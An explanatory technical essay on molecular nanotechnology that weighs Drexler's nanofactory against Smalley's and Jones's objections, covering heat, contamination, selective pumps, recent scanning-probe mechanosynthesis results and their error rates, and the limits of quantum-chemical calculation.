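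Converting all these figures to heat per kilogram makes them comparable. Those for *E. coli* refer to dry weight.

| Process | Heat per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit per carbon atom, Landauer's minimum | 0.14 MJ |
| Copying *E. coli*, England's estimated minimum | 0.8 to 1.7 MJ |
| Copying *E. coli*, actual | about 5 MJ |
| Drexler's nanofactory, calculated | about 4 MJ |

Drexler estimated that his nanofactory would give off about as much heat per kilogram as a growing bacterium, so the estimate is not absurd, and it breaks no thermodynamic limit. But it depends on the friction estimates that Jones questioned, whereas the bacterium's heat output has been measured. If the true figure were ten times higher, a factory working at the same rate would give off 11 kilowatts, which its owner could handle with better cooling or slower production.

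Rintamaki reports Freitas's argument that waste heat from free-living replicators would make an outbreak of grey goo easy to detect. At 4 MJ per kilogram, a million tonnes of replicators copying themselves every hour would give off about 1.1 trillion watts, roughly a third of the world's average electricity consumption. If they took a thousand hours to copy themselves, they would give off about a thousandth as much and be much harder to notice.

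## Water, vacuum and contamination

In the Naval Academy simulation, a single stray ethane molecule reacted with the diamond surfaces sliding over it. Most assembler designs therefore seal their machinery off from air and water. Smalley doubted that precise chemistry was possible without water.

### Smalley's dilemma

In the letters that Baum presented in 2003, Smalley argued to Drexler that if an assembler's tools work like enzymes, they need water and so can't build anything that is unstable in it. He pointed out that living things make no silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. If the tools work without water, he said, they need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries". Water dissolves ions, forms hydrogen bonds and helps proteins fold by driving their oily parts together, and Smalley asked what would do this in a dry machine.

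Drexler chose a dry machine, with no enzymes or solvent. He said little about the wet alternative, though Smalley's case against it is weaker than Smalley made it sound.

Enzymes can work with very little water. In 1984 Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov found that a digestive enzyme from pigs worked in a liquid that was 99 percent organic solvent. When they dried the enzyme further, it stayed active for hours at 100°C. Enzymes are usually much slower in such solvents, but some can make products in them that water would break apart.

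Organisms also make harder things than Smalley's phrase "the meat and bone of biology" suggests. Diatoms, a group of single-celled algae, build finely patterned shells of silica, the main ingredient of glass. Some bacteria grow crystals of magnetite, a magnetic iron oxide, and line them up so that they work like a compass needle. But both materials are stable in water, and Smalley had already listed rock among the things biology can make in an earlier letter. His example of copper was a poor one, because factories routinely plate copper onto circuit boards from a solution in water.

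His argument works better for aluminium, titanium and silicon. These materials last in water because a thin skin of oxide protects them. A machine that built them atom by atom would expose a fresh surface at every step, and the water would turn each new layer into oxide.

Diamond is stable in water, but the tools for making it might not be. The bare carbon pair on CBN's tool binds a hydrogen atom with an energy of about 5.7 eV, compared with about 5.2 eV for a hydrogen atom in a water molecule, so the tool could be used up by taking hydrogen from water. Enzymes can sometimes protect a reactive group from reacting with water. In 2016 Frances Arnold's group at Caltech altered a bacterial protein so that it joined carbon to silicon, which no known organism does. The protein held a very reactive carbon group on an iron atom until the group reacted with a silicon compound. However, the product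 was a small molecule, which is very different from a crystal.

A machine working in water cannot build a material that water destroys faster than the machine can add to it. This is a physical limit on wet machines, but not an objection to assemblers in general, because a dry machine avoids it.

### Chemistry without a solvent

Manufacturers were already growing diamond without liquid when Smalley wrote his letters. In chemical vapour deposition, a hot wire or an electrical discharge splits hydrogen gas into single atoms in a chamber that also contains a little methane. These atoms pull hydrogen off a diamond surface at roughly 800°C, leaving dangling bonds where carbon fragments from the methane join the crystal. Freitas and Merkle note that Merkle's proposed tools would carry reactive groups of the same general kind.

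Vapour deposition shows that diamond-forming reactions exist, but it gives little control over where they happen. The fragments land at random, and the hydrogen corrects many of the mistakes by removing graphite-like carbon faster than it removes diamond. An assembler working in a cool vacuum would lack this correction.

CBN's experiments supply some of the missing control. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* reports that a molecular tool removed one chosen hydrogen atom from a silicon surface in 27 of 28 trials, with no voltage applied. The tool is a cage of ten atoms on three short legs, with nothing like an enzyme's pocket. An enzyme speeds up a reaction by lowering its energy barrier. The microscope lowered the barrier by pushing, from about 1.2 eV to zero by the team's calculation. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures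 on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* describes later work at 4 kelvin, in which a similar procedure left a pair of carbon atoms in the intended place 184 times out of 197.

Smalley asked whether anyone could do enzyme-like chemistry "of arbitrary complexity" with only dry surfaces and a vacuum. Precise dry chemistry is clearly possible, so the second half of his dilemma does not hold as a general rule. How complex dry chemistry can become is still unsettled and depends on how many reactions work reliably.

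### How clean the inside has to be

Drexler calls the inside of a nanofactory "eutactic", meaning that every molecule in it is where the designer intends. His molecular mills would help keep it that way. Freitas describes them as belts running over rollers about 10 nm wide, with each reactive molecule fixed to the belt so that it never floats free.

Ordinary air would ruin such a place immediately. At room temperature, air molecules hit each atom-sized patch of a surface about 300 million times a second. In a very good laboratory vacuum, at a ten-trillionth of atmospheric pressure, they hit each patch about once every ten hours on average.

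In a very small chamber, it makes more sense to count stray molecules than to measure pressure. A box one micrometre on each side holds about 24 million molecules of air at atmospheric pressure, but at the laboratory's vacuum it would almost always be empty. If one oxygen molecule got in, it would hit each atom-sized patch of the surface about ten times a second until it stuck or reacted.

The box can hold a gas instead of a vacuum. Merkle's "replicating brick", a sealed assembler that would float in liquid, would contain compressed neon. Neon hardly ever reacts, and Merkle wanted a gas to carry the pressure signals that would power and control the machine.

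CBN's researchers protect reactive parts by capping them with other atoms. Hydrogen covers most of the silicon surface, and an iodine atom covers the end of each tool until shortly before use. The researchers move the tool away from the building site before removing the iodine. A factory that used such caps would have to collect the discarded atoms, since they could contaminate it.

Researchers can clean a silicon probe by heating it to 1,200°C, and can do this at least a dozen times. But five minutes of heating blunts the tip, increasing its radius from less than 20 nm to about 1,000 nm. The same treatment would destroy silicon machinery with parts as small as the original tip, so a nanofactory would have to stay clean from the start or use gentler cleaning methods.

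### The feed-through problem

Jones's fifth challenge in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* is that a nanofactory has to take in raw materials and deliver products without letting in water or oxygen. He pointed out that anyone who has worked with vacuum equipment knows that the trouble comes from the feed-throughs, the places where something passes through the wall. Stray molecules would stick to exposed surfaces, and the grinding of the moving parts would then make them react in unplanned ways.

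Jones asked for the design of a rigid valve or pump that admits one chosen molecule and excludes oxygen and water "with 100% efficiency". Nobody could meet that demand. In the comments he told a reader that thermodynamics forbids perfect separation by osmosis, because the calculation ends in the logarithm of zero. If a stray molecule has an energy *E* higher inside the box than outside, then at equilibrium

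concentration inside ÷ concentration outside = *e*<sup>−*E*/*kT*</sup>

The right-hand side gets very small as *E* grows, but reaches zero only if *E* is infinite. A physical limit therefore rules out perfect exclusion, whatever the pump is made of. This limit matters little for assemblers, because a box can still be empty nearly all the time.

Thermodynamics also sets the least work needed to extract a molecule from a mixture:

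minimum work = *kT* × ln(1 ÷ concentration)

where the concentration is the fraction of molecules in the mixture that are of the wanted kind. At one part in a million and room temperature, this comes to about 0.36 eV per molecule. At one part in a billion it is only 0.54 eV, since each tenfold dilution adds 0.06 eV. Collecting enough acetylene for a kilogram of diamond from a mixture at one part in a million would take at least 1.4 MJ, about a third of the heat that Drexler expected his factory to give off. A factory that started with nearly pure acetylene would need far less. The minimum work is another physical limit that no designer can avoid, but it isn't large enough to stop anyone.

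### Filters in series

Drexler's proposed intake is a sorting rotor, a disc with pockets around its rim. Each pocket binds one kind of molecule from the liquid outside. The disc then turns the pocket to the inside, where a rod pushes the molecule out. Freitas describes a rotor with 12 pockets and about 100,000 atoms, including its housing, that turns 86,000 times a second to deliver a million molecules a second. He estimates that it uses from about 0.06 eV per molecule for a tenfold increase in concentration to 0.25 eV for a 10,000-fold increase. These figures are almost exactly the thermodynamic minimum at body temperature, so he assumes that the rotor wastes almost no energy.

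One rotor would not be selective enough, but several in a row can be, because their selectivities multiply. Freitas considers a wanted molecule that makes up only one part in a billion of the liquid outside. If each stage improves the ratio of wanted to unwanted molecules by a factor of 10,000, five stages are enough for a container of one cubic micrometre:

| Position | Unwanted molecules for each wanted one |
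|---|---|
| Outside | 1 billion |
| After stage 1 | 100,000 |
| After stage 2 | 10 |
| After stage 3 | 1 per 1,000 wanted |
| After stage 4 | 1 per 10 million wanted |
| After stage 5 | 1 per 100 billion wanted |

The container would hold about 10 billion small molecules, so about one filling in ten would still include an unwanted molecule. Freitas calls a slightly lower standard "100% process purity", a label that overstates the purity.

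A nanofactory handles many more molecules than that. One of Jones's readers suggested replacing his 100 percent with "6 sigma", which in manufacturing usually means 3.4 failures per million. At that rate, each of the factory's 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> devices would take in about 17,000 stray molecules while the factory made a kilogram of diamond from acetylene in 10,000 seconds. Drexler's target for a series of rotors is less than one stray in 10<sup>15</sup>. At that level, only one device in 200,000 would receive a stray per kilogram, and an average device could run for about 60 years before its first. If every stray disabled a device, the factory would still lose up to 25 billion devices per kilogram, so it would need spares.

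Engineers already rely on this multiplication. To enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion, they pass a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, each of which raises the ratio of the lighter isotope to the heavier one by less than half a percent. Even with ideal barriers, doubling the proportion of a scarce isotope takes about 160 stages. Freitas cites isotope separation as a precedent for his own designs.

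A factor of 10,000 per stage is much more ambitious. It requires a pocket to bind the wanted molecule about 0.24 eV more strongly than its rivals, which is harder when a rival closely resembles it. The factors also multiply only for molecules that go through every filter, and a leak around the edge of the last rotor would bypass them all. Water might also enter with the cargo, since chemists have found water molecules inside the oily cavities of proteins, and Freitas suggests that rotors may need drains.

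### Soft pumps and rigid ones

The main evidence that selective pumps are possible comes from cells, whose membranes are full of them. Jones argues that this evidence doesn't carry over to diamond, because biological pumps "only work because they are flexible". A calcium pump binds calcium ions on one side of a membrane, closes around them, and changes shape to release them on the other side. It favours calcium over sodium fairly well but doesn't need to be near perfect. Jones (2009), in *Challenges in Soft Nanotechnology*, also argues that a cell cannot be completely closed, because it needs a constant flow of energy and matter. The cell's machinery already works in water, so a stray water molecule does it no harm.

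Flexibility matters even in parts that look rigid. A potassium channel passes thousands of potassium ions for each sodium ion, although sodium ions are smaller. Biologists first attributed this to a stiff opening that fits potassium exactly. In later simulations, the walls of the opening jittered by more than the difference in size between the two ions, so an exact fit can't be the whole explanation.

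Still, some rigid materials are very selective. Fuel makers dry alcohol with zeolites, crystals whose pores admit water but are too narrow for alcohol. Hot palladium lets hydrogen through and blocks almost everything else. Both work because the molecule that gets in is unusually small. Acetylene is larger than water, so a simple sieve that admitted acetylene would admit water too. The factory would have to remove the water first or use a pocket that binds acetylene selectively by a property other than size.

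The closest thing to a worked-out rigid pump is Drexler and Merkle's design for neon. *Molecular mechanics and molecular dynamics analysis of Drexler-Merkle gears and neon pump* (1998) reports simulations of it at Caltech that represented every atom. But Foresight Institute's *Core Segment from Pump Designed to be Selective for Neon Atoms* credits the design only with "some selectivity", and Freitas and Merkle expect that hydrogen and helium could get through it. Neon is also an odd test because it is a single atom that barely reacts. A pump for acetylene has to hold and release a reactive molecule a million times a second while keeping oxygen out.

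Designers can make the task easier by choosing what the pump has to recognise. In Drexler's minimal assembler, which Freitas and Merkle describe, chemists would attach a distinctive "handle" of several dozen atoms to each feedstock molecule. A pocket should distinguish such a handle from oxygen much more easily than it could distinguish two small molecules from each other. For neon, Merkle suggested a different method. A pore wide enough for neon might also admit nitrogen, oxygen or carbon dioxide end-on, because these molecules are long and thin. He would make the pore too short to hold them when both ends are shut, and open only one end at a time, like an airlock.

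We don't yet know whether a rigid pump can be selective enough. Jones identifies no physical law that rules it out, but nobody has produced the design he asked for. Fouling, in which dirt gradually blocks the intake, looks more like an engineering difficulty than a physical limit. One reader proposed building many channels and replacing the blocked ones.

### Letting the product out

Products are much bigger than feedstock molecules, so no rotor can pass them through the wall. Merkle proposed that his small assemblers break the wall instead. In a version published by the Foresight Institute, the casing is a graphite tube about 1,000 nm long, inflated with some 37 million neon atoms. The machine builds two new assemblers inside, then opens one end of the tube to release them. This ruins the old machine, but the new ones leave with their own seals intact.

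A desktop nanofactory could use an airlock instead, as vacuum laboratories do. It would move the finished product into an outer chamber, shut the inner door and open the outer one. It would then have to pump the outer chamber clean before the next delivery. Water clings to the walls of steel vacuum chambers, and laboratories often bake them for a day or more to drive it off, so deliveries might be slow. A factory could reduce this engineering difficulty by making fewer, larger deliveries.

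Merkle also proposed keeping troublesome molecules out of the liquid around his assembler, which would allow a simpler intake but require a cleaner environment. Factory owners can buy purified feedstock and filter it again before use. A medical robot has to work in blood, which contains thousands of substances, many of them sticky. A pump good enough for a nanofactory might therefore fail in a medical robot or a free-living replicator.

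## What experiments have built

Nobody has built the pumps, seals or airlocks that a nanofactory would need. Experimenters have worked on the more basic step of changing one chosen bond with a mechanical push or pull. The largest carbon pattern they have made contains only 18 atoms, on a silicon surface a few degrees above absolute zero. But the experiments can settle some questions that Drexler and Smalley could only argue about.

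### Moving silicon atoms by force

IBM's researchers spelled their company's name by sliding xenon atoms into place with a microscope tip, which worked because xenon hardly bonds to anything. Silicon atoms bond strongly to one another. Schofield, Fisher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* that in materials like this, an experimenter usually cannot move an atom after it lands, and so has to place it correctly the first time.

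Since the early 1990s, researchers have used electrons from a microscope's tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from hydrogen-coated silicon. They then let in a gas that reacts only at the bare spots. They first placed single phosphorus atoms this way in 2003, and have since made transistors that depend on one atom. About 97 percent of attempts to place a single arsenic atom succeed. The method is precise, but it isn't mechanosynthesis, because electrons break the bonds and the gas molecules arrive by chance.

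Also in 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues moved silicon atoms by force alone. They cooled a silicon crystal to 78 kelvin and lowered the tip of an atomic force microscope until it pressed gently on one chosen atom in the top layer. Withdrawing the tip removed the atom and left a gap. Pressing the tip into a gap could also leave a silicon atom there. *Mechanical Atom Manipulation and Artificial Nanostructuring at Low Temperature* (Oyabu, Custance and colleagues, 2006) attributes this to the short-range chemical force between the surface and the last atom of the tip. The experiment was a small answer to Smalley's worry about sticky fingers, in the same year as his letters to Drexler.

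Five years later, some of the same researchers found a way to swap atoms. They pressed a tip carrying silicon against a surface layer of tin. The tip's last atom briefly paired with the tin atom below it, and the two could change places. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS, 2008) reported that the pair's mechanical properties control the exchange, and that the method also worked on other semiconductors. The researchers used it to write silicon's chemical symbol, "Si", at room temperature.

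A swap leaves the surface as flat as before, so it can't build anything upwards. The operators also couldn't directly see the end of the tip, which supplied the atoms and could change shape during use.

### Ten months on diamond

Philip Moriarty's long argument with Drexler's supporters led him to join the Nanofactory Collaboration, where his group at the University of Nottingham was the only one doing experiments. Freitas, Merkle and others had designed tools to place pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. Moriarty had called even the simplest of these reactions nearly impossible in practice, but he thought they were worth testing. His group began experiments on diamond in 2008 and gave up after ten months with only a few blurred images of the surface.

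The tip caused the most trouble. On silicon, an experimenter can restore a spoiled tip by pushing it lightly into the surface or applying a voltage pulse, which gives it a fresh end of silicon atoms. Diamond is too hard for this, so Moriarty's group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces also take a lot of preparation, whereas a silicon crystal needs little more than heating to about 1,200°C.

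These are engineering difficulties, and they don't show whether a tool could add carbon to diamond. The group never saw the surface clearly enough to find out. It switched to silicon, where it used a tip to flip pairs of surface atoms back and forth.

A computational physicist who reviewed this work in 2023 judged the research "fairly dead" because he found hardly any mention of it after 2013. Moriarty told him that nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, and that routinely picking up an atom and then dropping it was much harder than sliding one. His judgment was fair on the published evidence, but Merkle, Freitas and several colleagues received a US patent on mechanosynthesis the same year, and the company behind the work, CBN Nano Technologies, began publishing its results in 2025. Moriarty's own group has also made progress. *From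 London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of work at Nottingham, where researchers have assembled metal clusters one atom at a time from a tip.

### Turning the microscope round

To repeat a chemical reaction, experimenters need to know the reactants. With an ordinary scanning probe, one reactant is the end of the tip, and they usually have to guess exactly how its atoms are arranged.

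The Nottingham group had come across a partial solution. It picked up a single buckyball on a tip and scanned a silicon surface at 4.5 kelvin, and each silicon atom appeared as a five-lobed shape. The surface atoms were sharper than the ball, so each shape was an image of the ball's underside, which had a pentagon facing down.

*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* describes an instrument that CBN's team built on this reversal. The moving probe is a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall. Heating gives its top a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across. A silicon wafer below it holds sparsely scattered upright molecules, and each one traces an image of the terrace as it passes overhead. The terrace is the building site, and the molecules serve as both the microscope's tips and the tools. One molecule can reach an area of the probe up to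 100 nanometres across. Moving to the next molecule has the same effect as fitting a new tip, but the operator can see the same site again at once.

Chemists make these three-legged tools by ordinary synthesis. The working end is a pair of carbon atoms under the iodine cap. Some molecules land in the wrong position, but they tend to give fainter images, so the operator can avoid them.

To remove one hydrogen atom from the terrace, the team goes through these steps:

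1. Scan the site with a capped molecule and choose the hydrogen atom.
2. Raise the voltage, usually to around 4 volts, until the iodine comes off. The measured height jumps by about 0.2 nm.
3. Line up the bare carbon with the target, set the voltage to zero and switch off the control that keeps the gap steady.
4. Close the gap by 0.2 nm, withdraw and scan again. If nothing has changed, repeat the approach 0.05 nm deeper.
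5. Move to a fresh, capped molecule and use it to check the site.

In the team's published example, the hydrogen moved when the approach reached 0.35 nm. In the older method of removing hydrogen, electrons from the probe break the bond, but they can't do so here because no current flows at zero voltage. The team succeeded in 27 of 28 trials, all at 4.4 kelvin, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 82 to 99 percent.

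### Placing carbon two atoms at a time

Adding atoms is harder than removing them because the tool has to release them. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, published in May 2026, describes how CBN's team placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on the terrace.

The silicon atoms on the terrace form rows with shallow troughs between them, and hydrogen covers them all. The team first removes two hydrogen atoms facing each other across a trough, which leaves two silicon atoms with free bonds. It then uncaps a tool, brings the bare carbon pair to the middle of the trough and sets the voltage to zero. As the gap between the tool and the surface closes, the end of the pair bonds to one of the two silicon atoms. As the gap opens again, the bond between the carbon and the tool breaks, though the team had calculated that this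 bond and the new one were almost equally strong. The pair stands on the silicon for a moment, then tips over and bonds to the silicon atom on the other side of the trough.

Each pair uses up one tool, so the team moves to a new molecule for the next pair. The team made an X this way from nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. The pairs stayed in place for days to weeks of scanning at 4 kelvin.

The team could also add carbon to carbon by lining up a new tool with a pair of carbon atoms already on the surface. The two pairs joined into a chain of four atoms, with each end bonded to silicon. Nobody had reported this structure before. The longest test was a sequence of four placements that ended with two such chains side by side.

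| What the team was trying to make | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| A second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| A four-atom chain from one of the pairs | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| A four-atom chain from the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplied together, the four yields give a 70 percent chance of completing the sequence without a mistake. The last step has the lowest yield, but that figure comes from only 32 trials, so some of the drop may be chance.

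Out of 351 attempts, 24 failed. In nine of them, the tool took a neighbouring hydrogen atom instead. Eleven left isolated features that never appeared again and that the team could not explain. One wrong product recurred while the team was making the second chain, perhaps because the new carbon had bonded to the finished chain beside it. If so, the problem would get worse in a larger structure, where each new piece has more neighbours it could react with.

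"Mechanosynthesis" describes the transfer itself. The team still used voltage to prepare the bare silicon atoms and to uncap the tools. It could probably prepare the atoms mechanically, since it had already removed hydrogen without voltage, but nobody has reported a whole sequence done by force alone.

### Bare silicon and a better tool

These yields depend heavily on hydrogen, which blocks every site except the two that the team has opened and so leaves the carbon few other places to bond. When Blue and colleagues tried the same tool on silicon with no hydrogen, it deposited its carbon in only 54 percent of attempts (107 of 197). Even when the carbon stayed, it could settle in any of three positions. Depending on the site, they got a particular result about 40 to 60 percent of the time, which limited them to sequences of about five steps. At 54 percent per step, only one five-step sequence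 in 22 would succeed.

Much of this difficulty came from the choice of tool. The redesigned tool for removing silicon succeeded in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. The team used it to remove about ten silicon atoms, one at a time, in an L-shaped pattern.

A perfect record over 163 trials is impressive, but it doesn't rule out occasional failures. A tool that failed nearly 2 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 163. At that failure rate, only about 16 percent of 100-step sequences would be free of errors. The record also covers only whether the tool pulled out a silicon atom. In some cases, a single operation also dislodged a second atom and left it loose on the surface.

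### Reading the images

CBN's researchers can see their products only through the microscope, and microscope images can be misleading. In 2013 and 2014, the Nottingham group and others saw fine lines between neighbouring molecules, exactly where hydrogen bonds should be. Nottingham's lines were almost as bright as the bonds inside the molecules, though by the group's own calculation a hydrogen bond has less than a tenth as much electron density. According to Alonso Perez and colleagues, Prokop Hapala and Pavel Jelínek then explained such lines almost entirely with a simple model in which the end of the probe shifts as it scans. CBN's tools are molecules on flexible legs, so similar effects are possible.

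Even so, the company has good evidence for the carbon pairs. The images match simulations and do not match known defects in silicon. The tool's own images change in the same way each time it loses its carbon. The strongest evidence is that a separate experiment produced the same structure by a different route. MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026), in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, started with acetylene, a molecule of two carbon and two hydrogen atoms, on bare silicon. They fired electrons at it until both hydrogens came off. The remaining carbon pairs took up the same three positions that Blue and colleagues saw with their mechanical tool, including the bridge across the trough.

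The evidence for the four-atom chain is somewhat weaker. Nobody has made the chain by another method, and the simulated image shows a detail that the real image lacks, which the team attributes to limited resolution.

All this work comes from one company, which has applied for patents and wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing. Blue and colleagues say that their data are not public, though academics can ask to see more. These are reasons to want another laboratory to repeat the experiments, but not to dismiss hundreds of recorded trials, including the failures.

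### What a 93 percent yield means for a larger object

A chemist would usually be very happy with a 93 percent yield, because purification can remove the other 7 percent. But an assembler's mistakes stay in the object, and every later step builds on them.

If each step works with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance of *n* steps without an error = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

With a 93 percent chance of success at each step, all nine pairs of the X would come out right on the first attempt about half the time. A sequence of 100 steps would finish without an error only about once in 1,400 attempts.

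Even 100 steps would make only a very small object. A diamond cube 10 nm on each side, thousands of which would fit inside a bacterium, contains about 176,000 atoms. Adding them in pairs would take 88,000 placements, not counting the steps that remove hydrogen to make room. At a 93 percent success rate, about 6,200 of those placements would fail. For an even chance of making a perfect cube, the machine would have to fail less than once in about 127,000 placements, a failure rate nearly 9,000 times lower than CBN's.

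These calculations assume that a pair is as easy to place on a large diamond as on a prepared patch of silicon, but nobody knows whether that is true. They also assume that no one detects or corrects mistakes.

### Checking, repair and spares

CBN's researchers already check each step, since they scan the site after every approach. This is slow, but it means that a failure needn't ruin what follows. Suppose that they find and undo a fraction *q* of their failures, then try the step again with a new tool. If the first-time failure rate is 7 percent,

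permanent errors per step = 0.07 × (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − 0.07*q*)

| Failures found and undone | 100-step sequences without an error | Errors in a 10 nm diamond cube |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | about 6,200 |
| 90% | 47% | about 660 |
| 99% | 93% | about 66 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | about 0.7 |

A team that undid 99 percent of its failures could finish most 100-step sequences even with today's yield, so the chemistry does not have to be nearly perfect.

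Researchers have made few repairs so far. Blue and colleagues used a second tool to remove one of the loose silicon atoms, and call this a preliminary form of error correction. Schofield and colleagues note that researchers can put a single hydrogen atom back on a bare silicon atom, which might undo the nine errors in which CBN's tool took the wrong hydrogen. MacLean and colleagues found that pulses of 4.2 volts or more could make a carbon pair switch between its three positions, and suggest that such pulses could eventually correct a pair that has settled in the wrong position. They cannot yet choose which position it switches to.

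Fixing all nine hydrogen errors would cut CBN's overall failure rate from 6.8 to 4.3 percent, but only about one 100-step sequence in 80 would then be free of errors. The eleven unexplained features are a harder problem, because it is difficult to undo a reaction without knowing what it made. In a solid object, the machine would also have to find and repair each mistake before the next layer covered it, because the microscope images only the surface.

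A builder who can't repair a mistake can throw the piece away and start again, but this is practical only for short sequences. At 93 percent success per step, a builder who scrapped the work at the first mistake would need about 20,000 placements, on average, to finish one perfect sequence of 100. Making ten perfect blocks of ten steps each in the same way would take about 150. This is a strong argument for building from small blocks, as Drexler's nanofactory would. But the reduction depends on joining finished blocks reliably, and no experiment has tested that with blocks of this kind.

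Spare parts help at the next level up. If only half of a factory's arms worked, 99.9 percent of stations with ten arms would have at least one good one. The factory would need to tell which arms were good and stop the bad ones from doing damage.

Errors are therefore a severe engineering difficulty at today's yields, but not a physical limit on how large an object a machine could build. It is unsettled whether checking and repair could be good, fast and small enough to work inside a nanofactory.

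### From 18 atoms to a factory

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a cryonics publication sympathetic to Drexler, concludes that "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" have proved to be design problems in these limited systems, not fundamental prohibitions. That is right, since CBN's tool delivered its carbon to a chosen site and released it there about nine times out of ten.

Experiments have done much less to weaken his objection that the list of useful reactions would be very short. Joining one carbon pair to another is the only addition to CBN's three reactions on silicon. According to Biostasis, conference abstracts suggest that the team will next try carbon groups with hydrogen attached. These have two different ends, so the team would have to control which way round they land.

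The distance to the machine in "Nanosystems" is enormous.

| | Best mechanical results so far | Drexler's nanofactory |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Carbon pairs and four-atom chains on silicon | Diamond and similar solids |
| Temperature | 4 K for adding carbon, 77 K for removing silicon | Room temperature |
| Size | 18 added carbon atoms | Arms of four million atoms, products of a kilogram |
| Failures | 3 to 16 in 100 when adding carbon | About 1 misplaced molecule in 10<sup>15</sup> |
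| Speed | One operation at a time, with a scan after each | Over a million operations a second per device |
| Tools | Used once | Reloaded and used again |
| Copying | None | Doubles in under three hours |

The most important gap is diamond, because no one has yet used a tool to add even one carbon atom to it. In CBN's pairs and chains, each carbon bonds to only two neighbours instead of diamond's four, so the structures are closer to short pieces of wire than to a solid. To build diamond, a tool would have to repeatedly add carbon to a diamond surface and link it sideways into a rigid network.

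The inverted microscope might avoid the problem that stopped Moriarty, since an operator who spoils a tip can move to another molecule. But the microscope would need a clean, flat piece of diamond at the end of the probe. CBN makes its silicon terraces by heating them to 1,200°C, and heating bare diamond that much risks turning its surface to graphite. The diamond would also have to conduct electricity, which it does only when it contains an impurity such as boron.

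More is known about room temperature, because the Japanese group swapped silicon and tin atoms there in 2008. But nobody has published a test of CBN's tools at that temperature. CBN's carbon yields all come from 4 kelvin, where almost nothing on the surface moves unless the microscope moves it. At room temperature the tool's legs would shake more, and a carbon pair just released from its tool could settle in more ways.

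There is no large three-dimensional part either. The X is one carbon pair high, and the L is a trench that exposes the silicon underneath. The four-atom chain comes closest to building upwards, since the second pair went on top of the first, but the chain then bonded to the surface at both ends. None of these structures moves or does mechanical work, so they do not test Jones's doubts about gears, bearings and motors.

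Fast placement and self-copying are even further off. Each placement takes several scans, and the operator has to find a new tool molecule that is standing upright. Reloading used tools is the obvious next step, because otherwise a machine would need a new molecule for every pair of atoms it placed. The apparatus also makes none of its own parts. Chemists make the tools in flasks, other workers etch the silicon pyramids, and the microscope is a large laboratory instrument that needs liquid helium and a very high vacuum.

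## How far calculation can replace trial and error

CBN's team made 351 attempts to learn how reliably one kind of tool adds carbon to one kind of surface. A designer who could calculate such results in advance would need far fewer attempts, and some people expect a superintelligence to need almost none. The Schrödinger equation, published in 1926, governs these reactions, but physicists can't solve it exactly for anything as large as a tool and a surface, and their approximations are sometimes too rough to predict which of two bonds will break.

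### Why nobody solves the equation exactly

The Schrödinger equation gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms, and so the height of every barrier between one arrangement and another. To solve it, a computer has to find the wave function, which assigns a number to every possible combination of positions of all the electrons. Each electron has three coordinates. Storing the wave function at only 10 points along each coordinate takes 1,000 numbers for one electron and a million for two. In general,

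numbers to store = 10<sup>3 × number of electrons</sup>

With 27 electrons this comes to 10<sup>81</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues tested a tool on a simulated slab of diamond with 160 carbon and 40 hydrogen atoms, which together have 1,000 electrons.

Better bookkeeping greatly reduces these numbers, but the computation required by the known exact methods still grows exponentially. No computer that fits in the universe could treat the slab this way, so chemists approximate. One of their most trusted methods, coupled cluster theory, usually gets energy differences right to within about 0.04 eV for ordinary molecules. Doubling the size of the molecule multiplies the computation for the standard form of this method by about 128, which limits it to a few dozen atoms unless chemists add further shortcuts.

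Most simulations of mechanosynthesis use density functional theory (DFT), which takes less computation than solving for the wave function. It replaces the wave function with the electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density is enough to determine the lowest energy. Doubling the number of electrons typically makes the computation about eight times greater, so a computer can handle hundreds of atoms.

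However, the proof doesn't give a formula for one part of the energy, the exchange-correlation energy, which reflects how electrons avoid one another. Chemists have to choose an approximate formula. The simplest type uses only the density at each point, while a slightly better type also uses how steeply the density changes there.

Small errors in calculated energy barriers can cause large errors in the predicted ratio between two reaction rates, because that ratio depends exponentially on the difference between the barriers. The table shows how far off the predicted ratio could be. These are rough typical values, since the error varies a lot between systems.

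| Error in the barrier difference | Typical source | Error in the predicted ratio at 300 K | The same at 77 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 eV | Coupled cluster theory | about 5 times | about 400 times |
| 0.1 eV | A good modern version of DFT | about 50 times | about 3.5 million times |
| 0.4 eV | A cheap version of DFT | about 5 million times | about 10<sup>26</sup> times |

Cooling a machine makes its reactions more selective, but when two energy barriers are close in height, cooling also makes it harder to predict which reaction will dominate. If the calculated difference between the barriers is much larger than its likely error, the designer knows which one will and can usually ignore the exact ratio of the reaction rates.

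DFT tends to be least accurate when bonds are half broken, which happens in every mechanosynthetic step. For example, Freitas's team calculated whether two of its tools would fuse if they met, and found barriers to fusion of about 1.9 eV. The team warned that its method overestimates such barriers considerably, so the tools might fuse at room temperature. By the usual rate formula, two touching tools would last about 260 billion years before fusing if the barrier were 1.9 eV, but about two minutes if it were 0.9 eV.

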